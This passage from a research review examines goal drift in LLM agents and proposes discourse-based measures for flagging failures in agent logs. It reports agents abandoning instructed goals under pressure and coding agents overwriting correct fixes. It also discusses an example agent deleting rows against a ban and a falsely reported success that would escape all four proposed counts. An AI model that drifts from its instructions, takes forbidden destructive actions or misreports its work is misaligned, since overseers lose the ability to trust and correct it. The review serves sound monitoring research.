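But the effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also had agents order a hospital queue so that insured patients came before uninsured ones, while under pressure to treat the sickest first. When agents took over from one that had drifted and were given its log, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than trading does. It may also matter that patients leave the queue, while bad investments stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them.

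### Whether the agent still knows its goal

In another test, GPT-4o mini was supposed to switch from minimizing emissions to maximizing profit, and other models took over from it ten quarters later. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift. Most of the others named the right goal and invested each new budget accordingly, but they didn't sell the old low-emission stocks.

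Qwen3-235B did the same in a run it had carried out from the start. It wrote that maximizing profit was now the sole objective and called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, although its instructions said that existing investments were part of the money to reallocate. It had correctly tracked the goal, the phase and the state of its portfolio. A tracking failure alone can't explain this, because the model had identified what to do but didn't do it.

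Some apparent drift may be a misunderstanding. After taking over a log, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't explicitly mention existing investments, but not when the prompt did.

The best support for the view that goal drift is a failure to track the discourse comes from a test in which the system prompt changed. After the models had spent 15 quarters maximizing profit, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximizing profit. In the log printed in the paper, Claude ranks the stocks by growth and never mentions the new goal. Menon and colleagues point out that a model might instead have noticed the change and chosen to follow the earlier pattern.

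This kind of tracking is also unusual because no message announced the change. The instructions at the top of the log just stopped matching the 15 quarters below them. In one run, the thinking version of Claude concluded that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". It adopted the right goal but misread its history, because its earlier trades had been correct under the old prompt.

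Agents' own statements of their goals are mixed evidence on whether drift is a failure to track the discourse. When Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of a run which goal they were following, agents that had drifted more were more likely to name a different goal or a compromise, which could mean that they had lost track of the original. But Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases of its instructions in detail, so it still had the information when it reported that it had abandoned the environmental limits and was now only maximizing performance.

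GPT-4o answered the same question by naming two high-emission stocks it should sell. Stating the goal apparently brought it back into use after it had stopped affecting the model's decisions. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) calls this kind of failure "behavioral state decay". Requirements and earlier findings stop influencing what the agent does next, so storing and retrieving them isn't enough.

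Drift seems to depend partly on the content of the goal, which a loss of tracking alone would not fully explain. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that drift was stronger in one direction than the other, and it lists value alignment as a possible factor alongside pressure and accumulated context. Arike and colleagues similarly found that pressure worked best when a message appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm.

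Menon and colleagues also tested whether models resist drift because they obey the system prompt over the user. They put a contradictory user instruction straight after the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt better than every model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it drifted readily in the other tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly obeyed the user, but they resisted drift better than Qwen. The test therefore predicts drift poorly. It measures which of two recent instructions a model prefers, whereas drift depends on how the model responds when an instruction competes with a long record of behaviour.

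No single explanation covers all these results. A pattern in the log best explains inherited drift. With the unsold stocks, the model retained the goal but did not act on it. Failing to track the goal is most plausible as an explanation when the instructions change without notice.

### How a model finds its goal

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a log might compete with the instructions. The researchers examined Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B's internal activity as it worked through a list of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information forward from earlier text, whose combined output represents the next job. Three tokens before the model began a job, they could use this output to get a correct description of it about 90% of the time or more.

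The model can't maintain this representation only by passing it from token to token, because each transfer uses at least one of the model's 64 layers and the goal becomes readable only after layer 40. That leaves at most 24 transfers, but the representation often lasted well beyond 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently re-reads the task description, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains.

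To test this, they took two prompts with different jobs still to do and changed which task description 250 heads read. The model then wrote the job from the substituted description about 94% of the time. In another experiment, they replaced the progress signal with one from a log where more jobs were finished. The model skipped ahead to the predicted job about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when they changed randomly chosen heads.

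This resembles the way models look up an entity's state when they need it. If agents find their goals in the same way, drift could begin when the instructions leave the context window, or when the log is misleading about what the agent has done. This is only an inference, because the prompts were short and the study didn't examine drifting agents.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levelled off in short conversations. If agents steadily forgot their goals, it would be expected to keep growing. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and increases the more they differ.

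In one task, a model spent eight turns rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a more casual style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. To describe the change in divergence *D* from one turn to the next, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

If *b* is negative, high values of *D* tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The level at which *D* stops changing on average is −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4. Reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. In the customer task, reminders reduced the average divergence of all three models by 6% to 12%.

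Eight turns provide only seven changes for fitting the line. We would also expect a slope close to −1, like that of Llama 3.1 70B, if divergence varied at random from turn to turn. The results are therefore evidence against divergence growing steadily over a few turns, but weak evidence that anything pulls a model back towards its goal. The measure also counts differences from GPT-4.1 that are unrelated to the goal, such as different word choices.

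These findings are compatible with those of Arike and colleagues, whose agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. A longer phase contained more examples of the opposite behaviour, and length without those examples had little effect.

### Coding agents that destroy correct work

Coding agents sometimes fail in a way that looks like drift. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 logs of agents trying to fix real bugs in open-source software, using seven models and three agent programs. The researchers compared the files and functions that each agent read and edited with those in a reference patch, the code changes that originally fixed the bug.

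They looked more closely at 914 edit-quality failures by one agent program, SWE-Agent, on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. In these failures, the agent edited the right functions but its patch still didn't work. In 363 of them (39.7%), the agent reached the correct code and then overwrote it or kept changing it without success. They call this coherence collapse, although it concerns successive versions of code rather than discourse coherence.

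| Sub-type | What happened | Share of the 914 failures | Share in the shortest quarter of logs | Share in the longest quarter of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing | The agent edited the right file at least three times, and none of these edits survived | 29.1% | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| Near-correct corrupted | An edit closely matched the reference patch, and a later edit overwrote or broke it | 10.6% | about 10% | about 10% |

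Thrashing is much more common in long logs, but it may be what makes them long. The risk of corrupting a nearly correct patch doesn't depend on length, so a full context window is unlikely to be the main cause.

In five cases, the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference and later broke it. All five original patches passed the full test suite when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. In one case, Qwen3-32B had fixed a bug in the web framework Django by turn 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again, replaced a larger block of code and deleted a line that the program needed.

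The agent was still trying to fix the same bug, so this wasn't goal drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also distinguishes an agent whose actions become less correct from one whose objective changes. By turn 34 the agent had already fixed the original Django bug, but it carried on as if it hadn't. In terms of the focus stack, it hadn't removed a purpose it had already achieved.

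In another log, GPT-5 more clearly lost track of the state of its work. It was fixing how Django reads dates, and two of its edits failed because it tried to replace text that its earlier edits had changed. It then abandoned the file and edited an unrelated one. Fan and colleagues use "state drift" for cases where an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the current one is in its context, and the failed edits may be an example.

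Two logs are too few to estimate how common these causes are. Kim and colleagues sorted the failures with a rule based on the number of edits and their overlap with the reference patch, so the 39.7% figure doesn't separate goal drift from state loss and other causes. The category itself seems fairly reliable. A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures and agreed with the rule on 90 when using three broad categories. The researcher labelled the other ten as coherence collapse, while the rule put them in other categories.

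Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI no longer considered the benchmark useful, because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Some of the 914 failures may therefore have been valid fixes. The five identical patches did pass the tests, but the models might have reproduced them from training data. On a newer benchmark with four programming languages, coherence collapse was the second most common kind of edit-quality failure (32.3%), after semantic errors (33.9%), where the agent edited the right place but got the logic of the fix wrong.

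### The link with entities and relations

These experiments show that the contents of a log can cause drift, but not which contents, because a drifting log differs from a good one in many ways, including its trades, reasons and wording. None of the experiments introduced an error about an entity or a rhetorical relation and then measured whether drift followed, so they don't show that such errors cause drift.

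*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) comes closest to separating the two kinds of failure, abandoning a plan and acting on the wrong object. An agent plays a puzzle game while ordinary code stores its plan and determines which object each action affects. The agent never abandoned its plan when the code stored it, but abandoned it at every step when the code did not. Even without the stored plan, it never acted on the wrong object, but the code was designed to prevent that error, so the experiment couldn't test whether such errors lead to drift. Each condition had only three runs, one of the three without a stored plan produced no score, and no agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 valid runs.

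Arike and colleagues print a log in which errors about entities accompany goal drift. The agent is supposed to minimize emissions. A tool lists the agent's nine holdings, but the agent leaves one out of its summary. It also describes a company that emits 3.1 million tons a year as a moderate emitter and one that emits 2.0 million as a heavy emitter. It then decides to spend half its budget on two high-emission stocks, neither of which is for sale that quarter.

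An entity measure could detect the missing holding and the unavailable stocks. But the agent bought the high-emission stocks because stakeholders were unhappy with the fund's performance, even though it had been instructed to ignore profit. It could have made the same decision with a perfect record of its portfolio.

Relations between statements may be more useful here, because agents' outputs sometimes show explicitly where they depart from the goal. In a log from Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o mini is instructed to maximize profit. It names the stock with the highest expected growth, then writes "but", cites criticism of that stock, and chooses a greener one. A parser could find this contrast, and a reviewer could see that the reason for the choice conflicts with the instructions.

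When Qwen3-235B continued a log in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, it wrote that a renewable-energy stock reinforced "our commitment to sustainability". This statement follows from the log without any contrast or change of subject, and conflicts only with the system prompt. A measure of breaks between neighbouring statements could therefore detect where GPT-4o mini began to drift but miss the drift that Qwen continued.

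## What has discourse analysis of model outputs found?

Researchers have applied discourse theory to language models' conversations, reasoning and summaries, although the studies of goal drift did not use discourse measures. Several researchers also recorded whether the model got its task right, so their results give some idea of whether a discourse measure can predict success or error.

### Conversations between two players

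Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, had language models play five games in which each of two players has information that the other needs:

- Chess: each player sees a different position from the same game, and they have to work out which came first.
- COVR: each player sees one picture, and they answer a question about both.
- MD3: one player describes a photograph, and the other picks it out from six.
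- Tangram: the same task with four geometric shapes.
- Name-game: each player has a list of people, and they look for the one person on both lists.

Each player could use 128 tokens, divided over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Extra turns should not lower scores, because the players could split the messages of a shorter conversation across them. But most models did no better with more turns, and in the two picture-matching games they all did worse. They often stopped too early. In MD3, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could use 16. Scores in the name-game rose with more turns, but mostly because the players had more chances to guess. With 16 turns, a program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, which reasoned before each message.

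One possible explanation was that the players lost their focus on the goal. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues turned the centering transitions into a score:

CS = 3C + 2R + SS

C, R and SS are the shares of transitions that are Continues, Retains and Smooth Shifts. Rough Shifts add nothing, and neither do turns that share no entity with the turn before, so the score runs from 0 to 3. (An appendix also lists a different set of weights, but those would give every conversation at least 1, and some of the reported scores are close to 0.)

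Scored by hand, the log about the customer table has three Continues and two Smooth Shifts, for a score of 3 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 2.2. This is close to the study's highest average, 2.41, even though the agent had broken its instructions. But the program that computed the study's scores matches noun phrases by their exact wording and doesn't work out what pronouns refer to. It would not link "it" in U4 to server B, or "a large log table" to "the log table" in the next line. If each utterance counts as a turn, it would find two Smooth Shifts and three breaks, for a score of 0.4. It would also match one player's "I" with the other player's "I", although each refers to a different player.

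Coherence did not reliably predict success. Among the models that didn't think first, the more successful ones tended to have more coherent conversations. But thinking lowered coherence even as it improved performance on some of the games. This is partly because formulaic exchanges get high coherence scores. In the name-game, one player might ask "Do you know a Pisces?" and the other reply "I don't know a Pisces." The two turns are closely connected, but players can go on like this without any plan for finding the shared person.

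People had played a version of MD3 in an earlier study. Their conversations scored 0.86, higher than every model setting except Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking, and they picked the right photograph 86% to 91% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that coherence helped people succeed with few words. It may have, but people also spoke aloud, had no limit on words or turns, and chose from a different number of pictures. They did this well with a score of less than a third of the maximum, so a low centering score is weak evidence that a conversation is failing.

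### Errors that never reach the answer

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It often includes false starts, checks and corrections, which rarely appear in the edited texts that RST was designed for. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a new set of relations. It uses a graph instead of a tree, so links can cross and a step can feed into several later ones. All links run from earlier steps to later ones, because a model writes each step without seeing what comes next.

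Each step has one of eight types: planning, reasoning, reflection, fact, restatement, assumption, example or conclusion. The user's prompt has its own label. The 14 types of link fall into four groups:

| Group | What the later step does |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Draws an inference, carries out a plan, restates something, adds detail to a fact, gives an example |
| Planning | Plans what to do next, starts a check, divides a plan into parts, switches to another plan |
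| Reflection | Approves of an earlier step, rejects or doubts it, expresses uncertainty about it |
| Validation | Reaches the same claim independently, or contradicts or corrects it |

Some of these would suit an agent log better than the usual rhetorical relations do. If the agent in the example log had written "next I will check the customer table", the graph would show a plan that no later step carried out. But the agent never wrote such a plan, and the instruction in U1 would count as part of the prompt.

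Pairs of annotators labelled 31 traces and agreed very closely, scoring 0.885 for types of step and 0.919 for links, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. All four annotators had co-written the paper, and they started from the same division into steps, so outsiders might agree less. The researchers then had language models label 1,260 traces that five models had produced on mathematics problems, science problems and debate topics. Measured against the human labels, the best models had F1 scores of 0.865 for types of step but only 0.646 for links. Language models are often weak at identifying links. *BeDiscovER* (2025), for example, found that prompted models trailed trained dialogue parsers by 20% to 30%.

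Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge to find incorrect steps in the mathematics and science traces, then followed the links from each step to see whether it contributed to the final answer. The table shows the results for the three models trained to reason at length.

| What happened to the error | Share of incorrect steps |
|---|---|
| Never reached the final answer | 79.6% |
| Reached the final answer, which was still correct | 6.0% |
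| Reached the final answer, which was wrong | 14.4% |

If this is right, the number of errors in a trace will only weakly predict whether the answer is correct. Models often abandon a line of reasoning or correct it within a few steps. Among steps that a model explicitly corrected, 64% were right before the correction and 84% were right after it.

The 79.6% figure is probably too high. An error seems unused if any link on its path to the answer is missing, and the automatic labels miss or misplace many links. The judge also saw only the earlier steps linked to the one it was checking, so a missing link could have made a correct step look unsupported.

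The result may not carry over to agents either. A wrong step in a calculation does no harm once the model abandons it, but rows that an agent deletes stay deleted even if it later changes its plan.

A model's comments on its own work were more informative. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the model's comment was favourable, 66.2% when it was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. A reviewer could use such comments to decide which steps to check first, but nearly half of the steps with negative comments were correct.

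Lee and colleagues also tested whether the links in the text match how earlier steps influence later ones inside the model. To estimate this influence, they hid an earlier step from the model and measured how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed. For traces by the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, these effects predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than a baseline that links each step to the ones just before it.

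So a step that begins "therefore" may not depend much on the statement it seems to follow from. Lee and colleagues also consider another explanation, that the method works poorly over long distances. In either case, a discourse graph shows how a text presents its reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the model to write that text.

### Signs of a wrong answer

Following an error through a trace requires accurate links, but cruder features may be enough to predict a wrong answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, built a detector called TRACT that only counts words, punctuation and steps. It takes ten attempts at the same problem and combines 11 features into one score:

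| Group | Signs of a wrong answer | Signs of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Many questions, wordy steps, steps that are no longer than the ones before | None |
| Structure | Words such as "maybe" become more frequent, step lengths become more irregular, at least one attempt has very many steps | Many steps with colons, a long individual step |
| Content | The attempts use different words halfway through and at the end, or return to the same name in consecutive steps | None |

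TRACT stands for "Trace Rhetorical and Coherence Trajectory", but none of its features is a rhetorical relation. Only the last feature involves entities, and it treats a return to the same entity as a possible sign of circularity, whereas centering treats it as a sign of coherence.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared TRACT with seven other detectors, which check, for example, whether the ten answers agree or have similar meanings. They tested whether the detectors responded to the reasoning or just to the final answer. In one test, they replaced every final answer with the correct one but left the reasoning unchanged. In another, they deleted the sentences that stated the answer.

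They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong attempt a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. Across five models and four sets of problems, TRACT had the highest AUC in 17 of the 20 comparisons when every answer was correct, and in 14 when the announcements were gone.

These tests put the other detectors at a disadvantage. One of them just counts how often the ten answers match, so it can score only 50% when all the answers are the same. The tests are a fair way to show what this detector relies on, but anyone using a detector in practice would have the original answers.

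On the original traces, TRACT's average AUC ranged from 59.1% for Amazon's Nova Pro to 78.4% for Nemotron-30B. Combining TRACT with whichever other detector helped most raised the averages to between 74.7% and 88.3%. TRACT therefore misses a lot that the other detectors can find. Because these gains are relative to TRACT alone, they don't show how much TRACT would add to a detector that already compares the answers.

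One of the four problem sets tests entity tracking. People swap objects, and the model has to name what one of them ends up with. With the announcements removed, TRACT's AUC on these problems was 84.1% for Nemotron-30B but 44.6% for Nova Pro, which is worse than guessing. Evidently, the same signs can mean different things in different models.

Much of TRACT's success also comes from comparing attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, its three content features alone had an average AUC of 80.3%, and two of them measure how much the attempts differ from one another. Such differences are closer to error-incoherence than to discourse coherence, and measuring them has the same drawback of needing several attempts at each task.

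*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) looks for signs of error within a single reasoning trace by labeling each sentence's function. The problems include logic puzzles in which a set of conditions, called clauses, must all be true together. Unsuccessful traces often began checking clauses too early, repeated similar operations and finished sooner, even though they covered about as many clauses as successful ones. Many could be identified before the model gave its answer. The order of the steps mattered as well as what they mentioned, which is encouraging for theories of discourse purposes.

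*Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that two reasoning models gave certain discourse words significantly different probabilities in correct and incorrect traces. *TRACE* (2026) uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to label sentences by their role. It found that logical progression was associated with correct answers, and too much hesitation with uncertainty.

However, a sign of good reasoning in people may not be one in models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared correct and incorrect reasoning traces from people and models. In the human traces, logical coherence took up a larger share of the correct ones than of the incorrect ones, but in the model traces it took up a smaller share of the correct ones. A measure tuned on human reasoning could therefore rank some incorrect model traces above correct ones.

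### Checking long summaries

The clearest evidence that discourse structure can help find inconsistencies comes from research on summaries. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, studied whether machine-written summaries of long documents were faithful to their sources. They took 3,138 summary sentences that people had already checked for errors and used an RST parser to find the structure of each summary.

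Sentences with errors tended to have a more complex structure. Of the sentences without errors, 23% were a single discourse unit, compared with 10% of those with an entity error and none of those with a coreference error. Length may partly explain this, since a longer sentence makes more claims that could be wrong. Sentences with errors also tended to be less central in the RST tree.

Zhong and Litman used these findings to improve existing fact-checking programs. Such a program compares each sentence of a summary with passages from the source and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports it. They made two changes:

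1. They divided the source at the main boundaries in its RST tree instead of into passages of a fixed length. For example, if the tree of a 688-unit article first splits after unit 648, so does the text. Sections that are still too long for the program are then cut further.
2. They lowered the scores of sentences that are less central or have a more complex structure, since these are more likely to contain errors.

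The second change works by raising each score *s* to a power:

new score = *s*^[(1 + *m* − *x*)(1 + *h*)]

Here *x* is how central the sentence is, *m* is the average for the summary, and *h* is the height of the sentence's own part of the tree. A sentence with a score of 0.8 that is 0.3 less central than average and has a height of 2 gets a new score of 0.8^(1.3 × 3), or about 0.42. With average centrality and zero height, it would still have a score of 0.8.

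The table shows the effect on the AUC of one program, MiniCheck, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Source documents | Average length (words) | MiniCheck | With RST sections | With both changes | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 4,407 | 78.7 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 67.8 |
| Government reports | 2,008 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
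| Legal opinions | 2,874 | 61.1 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| Meetings | 1,139 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 70.2 |
| Groups of news articles | 669 | 57.7 | 44.8 | 38.5 | 51.1 |

The gains are substantial for the four kinds of long document. For the arXiv papers, the two changes together added 7.6 points, of which 6.5 came from dividing the source differently. But the changes made MiniCheck much worse on the groups of news articles, which the parser had to process one by one because it could not handle several joined together. Across all the collections in the table except the legal opinions, the average AUC rose from 68.0 to 68.4 with the new sections alone but fell to 67.3 with both changes.

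The benefit also depends on the program. The same RST sections that helped MiniCheck with legal opinions lowered the AUC of another program, AlignScore, from 73.5 to 59.4. A developer would need to test the method on their own documents before relying on it.

Both changes give the programs information only about where the text divides and which parts are central. They leave out the rhetorical relations, such as whether one statement is a cause of another or a contrast with it. This may be an advantage, since parsers are better at finding spans than at labelling relations.

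This task is similar to checking an agent's final report against its log, because both compare a short text with a long one. Checking summaries doesn't test whether a long text contradicts itself, and a fact-checker would miss anything a summary left out. The agent's missing check is an omission of this kind, unless the report claims that everything is done.

### The same questions in different texts

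Other studies compare whole texts to find out whether models reuse the same structure. For their measure, QUDsim, Namuduri and colleagues divided texts into segments. For each segment, they had GPT-4o write one or two questions that the segment answers, leaving out specific names and details. GPT-4o then looked for sentences in a second text that answer the same questions.

Suppose a segment of the first text answers two questions. In the second text, four sentences answer the first question, and three of them are in the segment being compared. Two sentences answer the second question, and one of them is in that segment. The similarity in this direction is the average of 3/4 and 1/2, or 0.625. QUDsim also computes the similarity in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two, so the score is high only if each segment answers the other's questions.

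Models reused structures even when the content changed. In one prompt, the head of NASA has to explain to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In another, the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote nearly the same plot for both, with a briefing, reasons for the deception and a warning about upheaval. GPT-4o's story for the first prompt had a similar structure, while a person given that prompt wrote a set of memories. Obituaries by different models were also more alike in structure than those by different people.

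QUDsim was only slightly better than LLM judges at identifying which segments humans judged to match. Its F1 score was 0.38, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o mini and 0.32 for GPT-4o.

Similarity is also different from consistency. Two obituaries can both answer the question of when someone died but give different dates, and QUDsim would count them as a match. A model could write every report to the same template and end each one with a claim of success, whether or not the task had succeeded.

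Several other studies find structural differences between human and machine writing:

- *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares contributions to *New York Times* debates with texts by models. People followed one supporting paragraph with another 50.5% of the time, compared with 36.0% for models. Models went straight from support to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people.
- *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) finds that models produce flatter RST trees and rely more on simple relations such as Elaboration.
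- *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison by Ilinykh and colleagues of stories based on sequences of film images. Human stories had the highest overall score on five measures of coherence, but they were also less predictable to a language model. A measure that treats probable text as coherent could therefore prefer the machine-written stories.

These differences may help identify machine-written text, which is the purpose of *Beyond the Final Actor*, but they don't show which such texts contain errors.

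### Text length, tasks and baselines

The five main studies differ too much for us to compare their scores directly, but we can compare them by text length and by the strength of the alternatives they tested.

| Study | Task | Text length | Did the measure predict success or error? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Games for two players | Up to 256 tokens | Not reliably | Human conversations under different rules |
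| Lee and colleagues | Mathematics, science and debate | About 200 steps on average | Comments on a step partly predicted whether it was correct | None for predicting errors |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Mathematics, science, causal claims and entity tracking | Up to 2,048 tokens per attempt | Yes, but accuracy varied widely between models | Seven automatic detectors |
| Zhong and Litman | Summaries of documents | Sources of up to about 6,200 words on average | Yes, for most collections of long documents | Specialized fact-checkers and GPT-4o |
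| Namuduri and colleagues | Obituaries, stories and blog posts | About 455 words for models | Not tested | Word overlap, embeddings and LLM judges |

Only Zhong and Litman tested a discourse-based method of finding errors against a general-purpose LLM judge, GPT-4o. That model is now old, so their results don't show whether discourse structure would still help a current one. Zollicoffer and colleagues didn't compare their method with an LLM judge that checks the reasoning for mistakes, which would be the obvious alternative for most developers.

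The longest texts in the table are also human-written sources. The model outputs were much shorter, and none was a log of an agent using tools over a long task.

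## How could a discourse measure for agent logs be built and tested?

No published study appears to have scored long agent logs with a theory of discourse and then compared the scores with task outcomes. Eisenstein and colleagues did something similar with centering, but their conversations were at most 256 tokens long. The measure described here is therefore a proposal. Its parts come from published work, but nobody has tested them together.

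*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) rates agents' coherence without using a theory of discourse. An LLM judge rates a coding agent's side of a conversation from 1 to 3, based on whether each turn follows from the previous messages and whether the turns together lead towards solving the user's task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's ratings scored only 0.51 for coherence, compared with 0.70 for how natural the dialogue sounded.

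### Conflicts that an agent notices and ignores

In *Strained Coherence*, the closest existing study, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for places where a coding agent states a conflict and carries on without resolving it. In one log, the agent had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others, given that nothing influences a variable called U. An algorithm returned two links pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed both links without investigating why the algorithm had produced them, and failed the task.

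An LLM judge read 44 logs and found such conflicts in 16. The table compares it with three simpler methods.

| Method | Logs it picked out | Share of these that failed | Share of the others that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge looking for unresolved conflicts | 16 | 94% | 46% |
| Count of words such as "but" and "however" | 21 | 90% | 39% |
| Judge rating coherence in general | 38 | 68% | 33% |
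| Number of steps | 21 | 76% | 52% |

The judge with a precise definition was more informative than the one rating coherence in general, which flagged nearly every log. But counting words worked about as well as the precise definition. When each method picked 16 logs, 15 of the judge's choices were failures, compared with 14 of those picked by counting words. Unlike counting words, the judge also quotes the conflict and the action taken despite it, so a reviewer knows where to look.

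The result was weaker for a second model, Gemma4-31B. Among its 43 logs, 75% of those with a reported conflict ended in failure, compared with 55% of the others, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Pandya and colleagues also had no human labels to confirm that the reported passages fit their definition.

### Published parts for a measure

A measure of purposes needs to know where the agent moves from one subgoal to the next. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, had GPT-4o list the subgoals of household and shopping tasks and assign each turn of a log to one of them. A model then learned to estimate how much each segment contributed to the outcome. Training minimized

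(*R* − Σ*r*ᵢ)²

where *R* is the outcome of the whole task and *r*ᵢ is the contribution of segment *i*. The segments would suit a discourse measure, but the contributions are less reliable as a guide to where a task went wrong. In a single log with three segments and an outcome of 1, contributions of 1, 0 and 0 fit as well as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Some agents record their own subgoals, so there is no need to infer them. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), one model sets subgoals and another carries them out, so the consecutive turns under one subgoal form a segment. Both models also output the current state of the task in fixed fields, and an ordinary program compares these outputs. The paper likens this to the common ground that people need in conversation.

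The two models disagreed about the state at least once in 85% of the failed logs that Li, Zhang and colleagues analysed, all from grid-based puzzle games. But disagreements were common in general, so they may not be a strong warning sign. They occurred in 82.9% of the logs where the second model had pursued every subgoal it was given. Better evidence comes from an intervention, in which supplying the true state to one pair of models reduced the rate of disagreement from 61.9% to 7.3% and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. Accurate information would probably help an agent working alone too, so this is evidence that correct states matter, but not that agreement itself does.

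A long task may also return to a subgoal after hundreds of other steps. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives every step a "thematic scope", such as "Day 2 Itinerary", which stays the same until a language model detects a change of goal. Each step also gets a label for the kind of action and a list of the kinds of information it involves, such as prices. If a step contains "Book it", the system looks at earlier steps with the same scope or a compatible kind of action and replaces "it" with the hotel's name. A scope label can connect steps that are far apart, whereas a space on the focus stack disappears once its purpose is achieved.

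Yang and colleagues built this as a memory for agents, and it outperformed the strongest alternative by 35.6% at answering questions about long histories. They didn't test it as a way of finding failures.

The remaining part is the links between steps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and describes two main sources for these links. The software around an agent can record some of them, such as which model call started which tool. Other systems infer links from the content, for instance to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that inherited it. Inferred links provide more information than recorded ones but are less directly based on evidence.

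The survey also identifies two problems for any measure built this way. Different models or people can divide the same log into different segments and label them differently. Few logging systems record what an agent has permission to do, so a program would have to search the instructions for a ban such as the one on deleting rows.

### Four counts

These parts can be combined into four counts, each of which uses an idea from the theories of entities, purposes, questions or relations.

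| Count | What adds one to it |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity states | The agent states or relies on a state that conflicts with the latest tool result |
| Purposes that serve no instruction | A segment's purpose doesn't help to carry out any instruction, either directly or through another purpose |
| Questions left open at completion | The agent claims to have finished, but the log doesn't specifically say whether it followed one of the instructions |
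| Uncorrected contradictions | Two statements conflict, or a reported action breaks an instruction, and the agent never corrects this |

The program would first turn each instruction into a yes-or-no question. It would then divide the log into segments and have an LLM judge name the instruction that each segment serves, or answer "none". Without the "none" option, the judge would have to match unrelated work to some instruction, much as an RST parser has to attach every unit. Ordinary code could use the tool results to keep the table of entity states up to date. Whenever the agent claims to have finished, the program would go through the questions and would not count a general claim of success as an answer.

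Entity tracking would also reduce the number of comparisons needed to find contradictions. A log with 2,000 statements has 1,999,000 possible pairs. If the statements divide evenly among 100 entities, comparing only those about the same entity leaves 19,000 pairs. Checking every statement against three standing instructions adds another 6,000 comparisons. This second step is necessary because U1 and U5 in the example log share no entity under most analyses.

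The table shows the counts for the text of the log about the customer table, and for three other ways the agent could have reported its work.

| Report | Wrong states | Purposes that serve no instruction | Open questions | Uncorrected contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent also restores the rows, checks the table and reports both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent doesn't mention the slow server or the clean-up | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
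| The agent falsely reports that the table passed its checks and that no rows were lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

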